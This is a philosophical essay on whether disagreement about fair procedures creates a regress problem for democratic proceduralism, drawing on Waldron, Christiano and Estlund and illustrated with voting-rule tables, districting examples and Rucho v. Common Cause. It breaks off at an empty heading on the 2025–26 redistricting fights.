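# Disagreement about fair procedures as a regress problem for democratic proceduralism

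## What does democratic proceduralism claim?

Democratic proceduralism is a position in political philosophy about why people should accept laws they think are wrong. Its defenders hold that people should obey a political decision at least partly because a fair democratic procedure produced it, whatever the decision's content. "Democracy" is used here in the broad sense of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, as a method of making binding group decisions in which the members are in some way equal at an essential stage, for example by having one vote each in an election.

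The 1966 debate in the British House of Commons on a bill to liberalise abortion law shows the problem that democratic proceduralism addresses. Members disagreed about the moral status of the fetus and about the weight of a pregnant woman's freedom and privacy. These were disagreements about justice, but there still had to be one law, since a court cannot convict a doctor on one side's view and acquit her on the other's. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) recounts the debate in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*. The parties suspended their usual discipline, Labour and Conservative members spoke on both sides, and the debate fills about a hundred pages of the official record. The supporters won, and after further stages in both Houses the bill became the Abortion Act 1967. Norman St John-Stevas, a Catholic member who voted against it, still praised the quality of the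 debate and the moderation of the bill's sponsor.

Losing the vote did not oblige St John-Stevas to think he was wrong. A proceduralist would tell him that the way Parliament had made the Act still gave him a reason to accept it.

### Justice and legitimacy

That answer depends on distinguishing justice from legitimacy. Justice concerns which liberties, opportunities and resources each person is entitled to. Legitimacy is the moral standing of a decision or institution to be enforced or obeyed. Sociologists after Max Weber often use "legitimacy" to mean only that people believe in a regime's right to rule, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates this descriptive sense from the normative one. Proceduralists need the normative sense, because people can believe that a government has a right to rule when it doesn't.

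John Rawls called legitimacy a weaker idea than justice. Silje Langvatn (2016), in *Legitimate, but unjust; just, but illegitimate*, takes him to mean that a law can be unjust to a degree and still be legitimate if authorised lawmakers passed it in the recognised way. On her reading, legitimacy also depends on a law's origin, so a law with perfectly just effects can lack legitimacy because the person who imposed it had no authority to do so.

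To illustrate the second case, suppose that a panel of unelected experts may strike down any tax law it thinks unfair, and that it always replaces the law with a fairer one. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who defended the power of courts to overturn legislation, conceded that even here there would be a loss in self-government that the fairer taxes could not make up for. Waldron emphasizes this concession in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, a chapter of his book *Law and Disagreement* (1999). If something is lost even when the panel makes the law fairer, then how a community reaches its decisions matters apart from what it decides.

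On Rawls's account, the leeway is limited, and a grossly unjust law is illegitimate even if the legislature passed it properly. As Langvatn reads him, even a legitimate law creates only a reason to comply, which weightier moral reasons can defeat. Whether a law may be enforced is also a separate question from whether it must be obeyed. In *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, David Estlund (2000) gives the example of a driver who runs a stop sign when it is quite safe. Perhaps she does nothing wrong, and perhaps the state may fine her anyway.

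Some proposals for AI apply the same reasoning to disagreement about which values an AI system should have. Under these proposals, designers would use democratically made law as the system's value source, the body of norms from which it gets its standards of conduct. The case for using the law would then rest on how citizens made it, and nobody would first have to prove the law just.

### Two ways of judging a procedure

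Instrumentalists judge a voting system only by how often it produces the right outcome. In their view, democracy is justified if it protects rights and produces good laws more reliably than its rivals, and it would lose that justification if another system did better. The economist Amartya Sen made an argument of this sort when he observed that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press.

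The jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet assumes that a question has two possible answers, that each voter is more likely than not to pick the right one, and that the voters judge independently and sincerely. Under these conditions, a majority is more reliable than a single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With three voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, all three are right in 21.6 percent of cases and exactly two in 43.2 percent, so the majority is right in 64.8 percent. Critics doubt that real voters meet the conditions, because they persuade one another and share biases.

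The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the theorem's conditions held in a large electorate, the outvoted would have excellent evidence that they were mistaken. St John-Stevas would have had to change his mind about abortion as well as put up with the Act. Rousseau held a similar view, that a citizen in the minority learns she had misjudged the common good. This consequence is awkward for most modern democrats, who want to let the loser keep her opinion.

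The other test is whether a procedure treats the people who take part fairly. In Peter Singer's version, anyone who insists on her own plan for a shared life is in effect claiming to be dictator over it. These claims cannot all succeed. Giving everyone an equal say is a fair compromise because each person gives up the same thing. This kind of defence doesn't need evidence that the majority is usually right.

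### Waldron's argument

Waldron builds his case on two facts about modern societies: people disagree about what to do together, and they still feel the need for a common decision. He calls these the circumstances of politics, and both are necessary. People also disagree about the meaning of *Hamlet* and about whether bread becomes flesh in the Mass, but no legislature has to settle these questions because they don't need a common decision. Alexander Latham-Gambi (2020), in *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics*, thinks the need for common action is more fundamental, though commentators usually focus on the disagreement. He seems right at least to the extent that, without the need to act together, people could agree to differ.

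The disagreement in question is reasonable disagreement, which arises among sincere and competent people and does not come from bad faith, gross error or mere self-interest. Rawls attributed its persistence to the "burdens of judgment", the difficulties that keep conscientious people from agreeing even after free discussion. He applied the idea mainly to religion and the good life, and Waldron extends it to justice and rights. Two people who care deeply about free speech may still disagree about a ban on racist hate speech, and both may regard the case as central to the right. A written bill of rights does not help much, because its abstract wording is relevant to the dispute but does not resolve it. Waldron's view is not relativist, because it allows that there may well be a true answer about hate speech, even though people can reasonably deny it.

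Some objections carry no weight. Estlund imagines a citizen who rejects a proposal because it would give too much power to the fairies, and another who rejects any arrangement that doesn't make him king. The argument depends on how much disagreement remains after excluding such objections, and there is plainly a great deal on abortion, affirmative action and the rights of criminal suspects.

Waldron argues that a society's decision procedure must settle a controversy without reopening it, a point he traces to Thomas Hobbes. A rule that the legislature's decision stands unless it violates rights cannot do this, because people disagree about whether the decision violates rights. For a procedure to settle the controversy, people on both sides need to share a view of its legitimacy, and the regress objection concerns this requirement. It also follows that nobody can recommend a procedure to the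 whole society on the ground that it will deliver, say, pro-choice results, because pro-life citizens would have no reason to accept it.

He then sorts the remaining considerations into two groups. Outcome-related reasons favour a procedure because it is likely to reach good or just decisions. They need not presuppose the answer to the dispute, because one can judge which institution is more likely to find the truth about rights by comparing the institutions' biases, information and habits of argument. Process-related reasons favour giving a decision to certain people regardless of how well they will decide. In his example, a passenger on a bus might judge better than a parent whether to punish the parent's misbehaving child, but the decision is still the parent's. In politics, the main process-related reason is each person's right to an equal say in decisions that bind her.

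Both groups of reasons count, and they could in principle conflict. Waldron thinks they conflict little over whether courts should have the power to refuse to apply legislation on the ground that it violates rights. The outcome-related reasons seem inconclusive to him. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who thinks that only such reasons matter, observed that they support both sides. Legislators may be too partisan to care about a minority's rights, but people unaffected by a decision may fail to see what is at stake for those it affects. Courts have also erred, as when American courts struck down about 170 labour statutes between 1880 and 1935. The process-related reasons, by contrast, nearly all favour the legislature.

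To show why, he imagines a citizen who has lost on a question of rights. She asks why these five hundred legislators should decide for her and a quarter of a billion others, and why the legislators who shared her opinion did not get more weight. The answer to the first question is that she had an equal part in electing them. The answer to the second is that they used majority decision, which favours neither outcome in advance and gives each opinion the greatest weight it can have while all opinions count equally. Majorities choose the representatives and majorities of representatives choose the laws, so the result is roughly what a vote of the whole people would produce. Both answers would be much weaker if nine judges had decided the question. Few citizens have any real part in choosing the judges, and the judges also settle their disagreements by majority vote, though they do not represent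 people who could claim an equal share in that vote.

In *Law and Disagreement*, Waldron had put the point in terms of respect. Christopher Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, quotes the passage in which majority decision is "a respectful procedure" and more than a convenient device for getting people to act together. The political theorist Charles Beitz had objected that respect for people also depends on what the majority does to them. Latham-Gambi reports the answer that in a broad sense it does, but a society cannot use that sense to choose its procedures, because its members disagree about which outcomes are respectful.

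Waldron explicitly assumes that democratic institutions and courts are in reasonably good order, that people are generally committed to individual and minority rights, and that they disagree in good faith about what those rights are. If any of these conditions does not hold, his argument may fail. He also limits which questions a majority may decide. If someone must leave an overcrowded lifeboat, the passengers should not vote on who that will be, though they may vote on whether to draw straws or to send the oldest.

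### Is fairness enough?

Proceduralists disagree about how much a fair procedure can establish on its own. On the pure view, a decision is legitimate if a fair democratic process produced it, whatever the quality of the result. Someone who holds this view can still think the result unjust. On a more radical view, the vote makes the result just. Laura Valentini's *Justice, Disagreement, and Democracy* explains why few accept this. In 2009 Swiss voters approved a ban on building minarets. If the vote itself had determined what justice required, the people who argued beforehand about whether the ban was just would have had nothing to argue about.

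Estlund raises a simpler objection to the pure view. Tossing a coin between two bills is fair to every citizen, but nobody thinks it is a proper way to legislate. So something besides fairness must explain the authority of a vote.

A defender of majority rule can answer that a vote gives each person more influence than a lottery does, while keeping everyone's influence equal. Suppose three people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is equally likely to vote either way. Any one of them decides the matter when the other two split, which happens half the time. If they drew one ballot from a hat instead, each would decide it one time in three. With 101 voters, the chances are about 8 percent for the vote and 1 percent for the draw. But as Estlund saw, each person's chance of deciding the matter falls as the group grows, so anyone who wanted to maximise equal influence among the members of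 an assembly would want a very small one. It is also hard to see why giving everyone more influence would be fairer than giving everyone less.

Mixed views avoid the difficulty by also considering results. Estlund's own theory, epistemic proceduralism, gives authority to democratic procedures because they do better than chance at reaching good decisions, and better than any other arrangement that all reasonable citizens could accept. A coin flip fails the first condition. Rule by a wise elite may fail the second, since reasonable people can dispute who the wise are. Rawls combines procedure and results differently, holding that some laws are too unjust for any procedure to make them legitimate.

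Waldron's case against judicial review ultimately rests on process, but he takes outcome-related reasons seriously before finding them inconclusive. Critics often treat him as a pure proceduralist, though he rejects "a pure proceduralist's nonchalance" about what majorities do to individual rights. He allows that without some rights, no majority decision could be legitimate. But he denies that a society whose members disagree about those rights can let judges settle the question without loss.

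## How does the regress argument run?

The regress objection starts from Waldron's requirement that the two sides in a dispute share a view of the procedure's legitimacy. They may instead disagree about procedures, and they then need another procedure to resolve that disagreement.

### One tax at three levels

Imagine that a hundred-member legislature is considering an annual 2 percent tax on large fortunes. Everyone knows that 54 members support it and 46 oppose it. Supporters think justice requires the very rich to contribute more. Opponents think the tax takes what people have earned honestly and already paid tax on. Both sides are sincere and well informed. A proceduralist would tell them to vote, and if they do, the tax passes.

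The opponents then challenge the voting rule. They argue that a tax that falls on a few people should need two-thirds of the members, because otherwise a bare majority can make a minority pay for everything. The supporters answer that a two-thirds rule lets 34 members defeat 66, so it does not give each member an equal say. Sincere people could take either side of this argument too, and the choice of rule can decide the outcome, since 54 votes are enough for a bare majority but 13 short of two-thirds.

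So the country holds a referendum on whether taxes should need a two-thirds majority. The referendum is a second-order procedure, meaning one for choosing or changing how a society makes its ordinary decisions. Suppose 55 percent of voters favour the two-thirds rule. The tax's opponents say a simple majority is enough, while its supporters say a constitutional change should need 60 percent. If a simple majority is enough, the country adopts the two-thirds rule and the tax fails. If the change needs 60 percent, the old rule survives and the tax passes. The fate of the tax now depends on the threshold for referendums, and somebody still has to decide who sets it.

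Each side wants a type of rule for the referendum that it rejected for the legislature. This may be opportunism, but a person can consistently want laws to be easy to pass and constitutions hard to change. Waldron notes in *Disagreement and Response* (2006), a reply to several critics, that many people think the considerations relevant to constitution-making differ from those relevant to choosing a procedure for ordinary policy. If the two sides reason this way, the dispute at the third level is new, and agreement at the second level would not have prevented it.

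Waldron gives a good reason why a proceduralist can't say that the country should simply adopt whichever voting rule is in fact more democratic. New Zealand settled an argument about its electoral system with two referendums, about a year apart. He imagines that Britain had the same argument and the Queen decreed a system of proportional representation. Even if she chose the better system, Britain would lose some self-government. A citizen who asks for an equal part in deciding what democracy requires has the same claim as one who asks for an equal part in deciding about taxes, and it would be absurd to refuse her because her question was about democracy. But this argument also leads to the regress, because the reason for holding a vote on the tax is equally a reason for holding a vote on the voting rule, and then on the threshold.

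A proceduralist might require equality only at the top, where citizens choose their procedures, and accept anything they choose below that. In *A Dilemma for Proceduralist Theories of Democracy* (2024), Brian Flanagan gives the example of a few legislators who, after long reflection and discussion with their constituents, vote for a bill that a narrow majority of citizens oppose. It seems possible that they acted democratically. A proceduralist who requires equality in the choice of laws must deny this, since these legislators had more influence over the law than the citizens who elected them. A proceduralist who requires equality only in the choice of procedures can approve of their vote, but Flanagan showed that this proceduralist must also approve of an elected monarch, because citizens with equal votes could choose to have one person make all their laws. Ruling out the monarch therefore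 requires defending equality at the lower levels as well.

### The argument in steps

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano (2000), in *Waldron on law and disagreement*, put the objection in a single sentence. If Waldron is right, people will disagree at every stage, and if each dispute must go to a higher procedure, "we will be unable to stop the regress of procedures". The sentence contains two "ifs" and leaves some steps unstated. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

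1. Need: People reasonably disagree about whether a law is just, and they need a common decision about it.
2. Referral: When people reasonably disagree about something on which they need a common decision, a decision about it is legitimate only if a legitimate procedure produced it.
3. Parity: People disagree about every procedure as deeply and as reasonably as they disagree about justice, and they need common decisions about procedures too.
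4. Ascent: A decision about which procedure to use must come from a further, higher procedure.
5. Completion: A procedure has no legitimacy to pass on unless the series of procedures above it comes to an end.

Need, Referral, Parity and Ascent together imply that a legitimate law would require an endless series of procedures. If we add Completion, it follows that no law is legitimate.

The need for a common decision can't be taken for granted, because people differ in how much they want one. In *Disagreement and Response*, Waldron gives the example of the American abolitionist John Brown, who may have been willing to cooperate with his fellow citizens on many matters but preferred to take his chances alone on slavery. Others who hated slavery just as sincerely were prepared to comply with a settlement that allowed it. The regress never starts for Brown on that question, because he wasn't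 looking for a procedure to settle it.

Referral is the proceduralist's own principle in a general form. Christiano takes Parity from Waldron, whose work gives plenty of support for the attribution. Waldron observes that citizens disagree about the voting age, campaign finance and the basis of representation, and that on constitutional choices it looks like "disagreement all the way down". He argues that they cannot escape this disagreement by choosing whichever procedure gives the best results. A libertarian and a social democrat would first have to agree on which results to aim at, and they would have needed an earlier procedure to do that.

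A similar puzzle in legal philosophy concerns the validity of legal norms. Oliver Black (1996) presents it as a set of theses that each seem true but cannot all be true. If there are valid norms, if every valid norm needs another valid norm to justify it, and if the chain of justification never circles back on itself, then there must be an infinite sequence of valid norms. Intuitively there is no such sequence, so we must reject at least one of the theses. The regress of procedures has the same structure, and every reply to it rejects one of the premises.

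Critics of proceduralism have tended to make three charges at once: that the series of procedures has no end, that proceduralism is arbitrary, and that it is self-refuting. An answer to one charge may not answer the others.

### Does it matter if the series never ends?

Waldron's main complaint about Christiano's sentence is that Christiano does not try to show that the regress is vicious. A vicious regress prevents what needs justifying from ever being justified, while a harmless one merely goes on for ever. Huemer (2016) observes that controversies over regress arguments usually centre on this difference.

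The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* includes an example of each. The harmless one comes from arithmetic. Zero is a natural number, every natural number has a successor that is also a natural number, zero is not the successor of any number, and no two numbers share a successor. So zero's successor is a new number, one, whose successor is another new number, two, and so on without end. Few people have found this worrying, since two does not depend on three to be a number.

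In the vicious example, Anne needs a bag of sugar and borrows one from Breanna. Breanna had none, so she borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and the borrowing goes on without end. Anne now has a bag of sugar, yet nobody in the series is a bag short, because everyone passed on what someone else had lent. If there were a last lender, however far back, we could say where the sugar came from, but there isn't one, so it has come from nowhere.

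Whether the regress is a problem depends on whether a procedure's authority is more like the sugar or the numbers. If the legislature's majority rule gets its authority only from a referendum, and the referendum gets its authority only from something higher, then the tax is in Anne's position. But someone who thinks majority rule is fair in itself will say that the legislature's rule has authority of its own. She can admit that people may always ask about a higher rule, just as they can always count one number higher, and deny that the authority of any lower rule depends on the answer. Christiano's sentence alone is compatible with both views, so Waldron's complaint is fair to that extent. But Waldron has a problem of his own, because he wants more from a procedure than fairness as he sees it. He wants people on both sides to share a view of its legitimacy, and if they don't, it is hard to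 see how the procedure could have all the authority it needs without getting some from elsewhere.

The philosopher Ricki Bliss, whom the encyclopedia discusses, offers a subtler defence of infinite series. She argues that each member of an endless chain may have a good explanation in the next one, leaving unexplained only why there is a chain at all. Whether that is a defect depends on what we wanted to know. For procedures, the referendum would explain the authority of the voting rule, a higher rule would explain the authority of the referendum, and every question about a particular procedure would have an answer. But the critic of proceduralism wants to know why anyone should accept the outcome of any political procedure, and the chain does not explain that.

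In any case, no country has an infinite chain of procedures to appeal to. According to the encyclopedia, an infinite series can be harmless in one subject but objectionable in another where we have reason to think the number of things is finite. An infinite series of events, each with an earlier cause, is harder to accept than the series of numbers because the past seems to have had a beginning. Political history certainly had a beginning, and a country has held only a finite number of votes and conventions, so anyone who traces them back will reach a procedure that no earlier procedure authorised.

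This is equally true of governments that aren't democratic. As Waldron points out, some person or institution always has the last word unless the chain of appeals is endless. If a supreme court strikes down the tax, its power to do so has to come from somewhere. The regress is therefore no reason to prefer courts or kings to democracy. It is a problem for anyone who thinks that a government's authority must come from a procedure that a further procedure has approved.

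### The charge of arbitrariness

A proceduralist tells the tax's opponents that they may not impose their view of justice on people who reasonably reject it, but she then imposes majority rule on the opponents, who reasonably reject that. They can ask why she may act on her view of procedures despite the disagreement when they may not act on their view of the tax. Waldron reports hearing this complaint from philosophers, and in a footnote he treats Christiano's regress as another way of phrasing it.

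The regress and the complaint about arbitrariness are better kept apart. A proceduralist could show that the regress is harmless because majority rule has authority of its own, yet still not explain why she may rely on a disputed view of fairness when her opponents may not rely on a disputed view of justice. If she does find a relevant difference between fairness and justice, she may still have no way to decide between two voting rules that both have some claim to be fair. Waldron replies that a society has to face the question of procedure whether or not its members agree about it, which addresses the complaint about arbitrariness but doesn't explain how the regress ends.

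### Estlund's inconsistent set

Sometimes the principles that generate a regress contradict one another, and then there is no need to ask whether the regress is vicious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an old objection to Plato's theory of Forms. Suppose that large things are large because they participate in a single Form, Largeness, that Largeness is itself large, and that a Form is always distinct from whatever participates in it. Largeness then needs a second Form to participate in, and the second needs a third. But the principles are inconsistent even apart from the regress, because they imply both that Largeness participates in itself and that it can't.

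Estlund finds a contradiction of this kind in Waldron. He attributes three claims to him, which can be paraphrased as follows:

- No Reasonable Objection: political power is legitimate only if it has some justification that nobody can reasonably reject.
- Deep Disagreement: people can reasonably reject any view about what justice, fairness or legitimacy requires.
- Fair Proceduralism: political decisions can have authority because they come from a deliberative majority process that is fair to all citizens and points of view.

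Any justification of the legislature's power to impose the tax will include some view about fairness or legitimacy, for example that a fair majority vote binds the people who lose it. Deep Disagreement implies that someone can reasonably reject this view, and No Reasonable Objection then implies that the legislature's power is illegitimate. The reasoning doesn't depend on the tax or on this particular legislature, so it applies to every government. The result is philosophical anarchism, the view that no claim to political authority is legitimate, and it contradicts Fair Proceduralism.

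Any two of the three claims are compatible, but nobody can consistently hold all three. Someone who accepts No Reasonable Objection and Fair Proceduralism can hold that objections to fair majority voting are unreasonable. Someone who accepts Deep Disagreement and Fair Proceduralism can hold that a vote binds even people with reasonable objections to voting. An anarchist can accept No Reasonable Objection and Deep Disagreement.

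Waldron seems to hold all three, though Estlund admits that Waldron never explicitly states the first two. In an earlier essay on liberalism, Waldron was sympathetic to the idea that legitimacy depends on what people who meet certain minimal moral standards would accept. His case against the courts also seems to need No Reasonable Objection, since he repeatedly argues that a disputed theory of rights can't limit what the majority may do. The evidence for Deep Disagreement is that he often warns against treating the views of conscientious citizens as too defective to count. Fair Proceduralism, or something close to it, is his positive view, because he thinks citizens have an obligation to obey majority decisions made under the right conditions.

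Estlund thinks we should give up Deep Disagreement. He accepts that people obviously disagree about everything, which he calls brute disagreement. But the claim that all their objections are reasonable, meaning that each is weighty enough to veto a claim to authority, is partly a moral judgment, so no survey of opinion could establish it. Every theory of legitimacy, including the theory that fair majorities have authority, faces some objections that are neither crazy nor vicious. If only crazy or vicious objections counted as unreasonable, every theory would be vetoed, and anarchism would follow. So anyone who wants to avoid anarchism while keeping No Reasonable Objection must be willing to call some sane and decent objections unreasonable.

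Christiano argues that this leaves Waldron with a dilemma. If there is reasonable disagreement about everything, there is reasonable disagreement about Waldron's own account of legitimacy. If Waldron has counted too much disagreement as reasonable, he has not refuted the philosophers he opposes, who think that some of the disagreement about justice is unreasonable. A proceduralist who dismisses objections to majority rule must therefore explain why a follower of Rawls may not dismiss objections to Rawls's principles of justice in the same way.

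Estlund suspects that Waldron resists this move because he fears that if some account of democracy were beyond reasonable objection, a supreme court might claim to be the expert on it and overrule the citizens. Estlund replies that the court would still have to show that it was likely to apply the account better than a legislature would, and people could reasonably doubt that.

### Obeying and enforcing

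Waldron suggested a different way out when he and Estlund discussed the book at a conference in Berkeley in 1999. He proposed that only the duty to obey must have a justification acceptable to everyone. The state could then be permitted to enforce a law against people who reasonably reject the grounds for it, even though they would have no duty to comply. In the tax case, a rich citizen who reasonably rejects majority rule would do no wrong by refusing to pay, but the government could still permissibly take the money.

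This proposal removes the contradiction if Fair Proceduralism is a claim about enforcement alone. Estlund objects that it also removes the reason for voting. If the state may coerce people on grounds they reasonably reject, whoever is right about justice could have enforced the best tax law from the beginning. Those who reasonably disagreed would have had no duty to obey, but on this proposal that doesn't matter. Waldron insisted on a majority procedure because he thought it wrong to impose a disputed view of justice. He can't drop that restriction for the majority procedure unless he has a reason to drop it there and not earlier.

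Estlund also asks what could justify the restriction. He thinks it comes from an "anti-boss principle", on which nobody has authority over another person unless that person could reasonably accept it. This principle seems to limit coercion as much as it limits the duty to obey. Estlund claims that the permission to enforce a law and the duty to obey it both need grounds that all reasonable citizens could accept, even though the two do not always go together, as his example of the safe driver at the stop sign showed.

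Waldron might reply that enforcing a majority decision is different, because a majority vote doesn't make any one person the boss. This reply has some force, since a vote of 54 to 46 is less like one person's will than a decree by whoever claims to know what justice requires. But it relies on the fairness of majority voting, and the citizen in the example reasonably rejects majority voting as a fair way to decide on taxes. Waldron would still need to explain why her objection stops counting when the issue is enforcement.

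In a more recent exchange on similar ground, the legal theorist Cormac Mac Amhlaigh argued that "political constitutionalists", who favour giving legislatures the final say over rights, are committed to disagreement all the way down and so have no basis for ranking legislatures above courts. Richard Bellamy (2016), in *Turtles all the way down*, answered that for political constitutionalists politics goes all the way down. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, he holds that any legal order must first provide stable and reliable political authority, in a way that recognises people's disagreements and isn't merely coercive. He thinks elections and parliamentary debate have certain advantages by this standard. This shifts the argument away from what all reasonable people would accept, but it may not answer Mac Amhlaigh, since someone who prefers courts could accept Bellamy's standard and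 reasonably dispute that legislatures meet it better.

### What each reply has to deny

Anyone who thinks that some laws are legitimate must reject at least one premise of the regress. Democrats rarely deny that people reasonably disagree about justice and have to act together anyway, so few will want to reject Need. Most will instead want to reject at least one of the other four premises.

Denying Parity means holding that at some level the disagreement ends or stops being reasonable, as Estlund does. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, describes how this might work in ordinary law. People who dispute a debt can agree on the court's judgment about it, people who dispute the judgment can agree on the statute that gave the court jurisdiction, and so on. The hard cases are those like the imaginary tax, where the parties still disagree at each higher level. Agreeing on an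 abstract principle may not help them much, since both sides could accept that every citizen should have an equal say and still disagree about whether 54 votes are enough. Estlund notes that a principle does not justify any actual political power unless some practical way of carrying it out is beyond reasonable objection.

Someone who denies Referral thinks that a decision on a disputed matter can have authority without a legitimate procedure behind it. A person who acts on her own view of justice denies it at the first level. Those who appeal to settled practice deny it at a higher level, when they say the highest procedure in a legal system needs only the acceptance of officials or citizens. Waldron comes close to this view when he allows a society to use whatever procedure it already has without claiming that the procedure is legitimate. All of them have to explain why a legitimate procedure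 is necessary at some levels but not others, so they again face the charge of arbitrariness.

Ascent is false if a procedure can rule on itself, as when a majority votes to keep majority rule. The series then ends in a circle. Completion is false if a procedure can have authority while questions about higher procedures remain open, as Waldron implies when he asks for proof that the regress is vicious.

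Rejecting Ascent or Completion does not, however, resolve the contradiction that Estlund found, because his argument does not depend on a series. A majority's vote for majority rule may have authority that no higher procedure gave it, but some people will still object to majority rule. If their objections are reasonable, and if reasonable objections defeat a claim to authority, the vote is not binding. To escape both the contradiction and the regress, a proceduralist has to show either that disagreement about procedures is less reasonable than Waldron suggests or that a procedure can bind people who reasonably reject it. Parity is the easier of the two to examine because it is partly a factual claim about which procedures people dispute and how much their disputes affect the outcome.

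## Do voting rules and district lines change who wins?

Suppose 100 voters have to choose one of three candidates for an office. Forty rank them A, C, B, 35 rank them B, C, A, and 25 rank them C, B, A. Everyone votes honestly and has an equal vote, but the winner still depends on the rule for counting.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first choices) | 40 | 35 | 25 | A |
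| Runoff (second round) | 40 | 60 | out | B |
| Pairwise comparison (contests won) | 0 | 1 | 2 | C |
| Borda count (points) | 80 | 95 | 125 | C |

Suppose 40 voters rank A first, 35 rank B first and 25 rank C first. A's and B's supporters all rank C second, and C's supporters rank B second. Under plurality, which Britain uses for the House of Commons, A wins with the most first choices. In a runoff between the top two, C drops out, her supporters move to B, and B beats A by 60 to 40. Pairwise comparison considers each pair of candidates separately, and C wins because she beats A by 60 to 40 and B by 65 to 35. C also wins under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second. She gets 125 points, B gets 95 and A gets 80.

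Each rule rests on a serious idea of fairness. Supporters of plurality think the largest group should get the candidate it most wants, though here 60 voters put that candidate last. Supporters of runoffs think nobody should take office without beating a real opponent by a majority, but their rule eliminates C, who would have beaten either of the others head to head. Supporters of pairwise comparison say that if 60 people prefer C to A, electing A lets 40 people overrule them. But only a quarter of the voters want C most, and with other rankings the comparisons can go in a circle and produce no winner. The Borda count uses each voter's whole ranking, but somebody has to decide how much a second place is worth. A wins if it is worth less than a fifth of a first place, C wins if it is worth more, and all three candidates tie if it is worth exactly a fifth.

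Waldron defended majority decision by arguing that it gives each person's opinion equal weight. This argument works well with two options, because all four rules then agree. With three options, it doesn't settle which rule to use. Swapping any two voters' ballots would leave the result unchanged under all four, so none of them gives anybody extra weight. A proceduralist might answer that legislatures usually vote yes or no on one proposal at a time. But somebody chooses which proposals come to a vote, and if C is left out, B beats A.

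Voters may also adapt to the rule. Under plurality, C's supporters could vote for B to keep A out. In a runoff, if 11 of A's supporters voted for C, whom they prefer to B, C would reach the second round and beat B. A new rule can therefore change how people vote as well as how their votes are counted, so it is harder to predict who will gain from it than it appears from the table.

### Fifty voters in five districts

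District lines can matter as much as the counting rule. Suppose a mapmaker must divide 30 Blue voters and 20 Red voters into five districts of ten, each of which elects one representative by majority.

| Map | Blue and Red voters in each district | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–4 in all five | Blue 5, Red 0 |
| 2 | 4–6 in three, 9–1 in two | Blue 2, Red 3 |
| 3 | 10–0 in three, 0–10 in two | Blue 3, Red 2 |

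The second map gives Red most of the seats with 40 percent of the voters. It "packs" 18 Blue voters into two districts and "cracks" the other 12 among three, where they narrowly lose. In the United States, drawing district lines to gain this sort of advantage is called gerrymandering.

Someone who cares about proportionality will choose the third map, since the seats match the parties' support. But no district on that map is competitive. If two voters in each all-Blue district switched to Red, Red would have 26 of the 50 voters but still only two seats, so the map is proportional only for the vote its designer expected. The first map is the most competitive, because two Blue voters switching to Red would flip any district. If that happened in every district, Blue would go from five seats to none.

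Whether compactness is neutral depends on where people live, although it may look more neutral because it concerns only shape. If the fifty voters occupy a grid ten squares wide and five high, one to a square, a mapmaker can divide it into five upright blocks, each two squares wide. If the Red voters fill the four western columns, two blocks are all Red and three all Blue, as on the third map. If they fill the two northern rows instead, every block has six Blue voters and four Red, and Blue wins all five. But the mapmaker could make this second result proportional by halving the Red rows into two districts, each five squares wide and two high, and dividing the three rows below into three Blue districts, each fitting in a box four squares wide and three high.

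One common measure of compactness, the Polsby-Popper score, is the ratio of a district's area to that of a circle with the same perimeter. The upright blocks all score about 0.64, and so can all five districts of the proportional map. With the Red voters in the north, compactness therefore gives no reason to prefer a proportional result to one where Blue wins every seat. Different measures of compactness can also give conflicting results. *Free Elections in the Free State* (2025) compared the five districts of New Hampshire's Executive Council with a large set of computer-drawn alternatives. The official plan's average Polsby-Popper score was typical of the set, but its lines separated many more pairs of neighbouring areas, which is a sign of a less compact plan.

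Another aim is to let communities choose their own representatives. Suppose ten of the Blue voters belong to a minority with distinct interests. The first map puts two of them in each district, so they have no majority anywhere, but Blue will lose any district where both defect. If the mapmaker puts seven of them in one district, they can elect their own representative but will have less influence over the other four. The model in *Distributive Politics, Representation, and Redistricting* (2026) implies that districts where a minority group is the majority may reduce the group's leverage over policy, and that spreading its voters out can, under certain conditions, make parties compete harder for them.

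But the community may want something other than leverage. PBS News' *After redistricting, a Black community in Louisiana faces a future* (2026) reports that residents of Scotlandville, a predominantly Black community, feared losing a representative who understood their struggles. A party that needs their votes would not necessarily make up for that loss.

### Rival ideas of fairness in court

In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether federal judges could strike down a district map for favouring a party too much. The case concerned a Republican map in North Carolina and a Democratic one in Maryland. The majority considered three ideas of a fair map and found a problem with each. Making every district competitive could turn a narrow statewide lead into an overwhelming majority of seats. Giving each party its share of safe seats would harm competition and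 the voters placed in the other party's districts. Traditional criteria, such as compactness and keeping towns together, are not politically neutral, because one party's voters often cluster in cities.

The majority held that choosing among these ideas raised questions that were "political, not legal". Even after choosing one, a judge would have to decide how large a departure from it was too large. For example, if a state's votes best matched a split of five seats to three, the judge would have to decide whether six to two was acceptable. The Court had looked for a standard since 1973 without agreeing on one, and it now concluded that federal courts could not hear such claims.

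In her dissent in *Rucho v. Common Cause*, joined by three colleagues, Justice Elena Kagan argued that the majority had given up just as lower courts were agreeing on workable tests. Those tests, she said, caught only egregious gerrymanders and did not allow judges to apply their own ideas of electoral fairness. She had a point, and it matters for the regress because disagreement about the best procedure need not extend to the worst. People who disagree about whether the first or the third of the imaginary maps is fairer may well agree that the second is unfair. *Rucho* is good evidence that no single idea of fair districting has won general acceptance, but weaker evidence that people can reasonably defend any map.

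The decision also left the dispute mainly to state legislatures and Congress. In most states the legislature draws the district lines, which help determine who sits in Congress.

### The redistricting fights of 2025 and 2026

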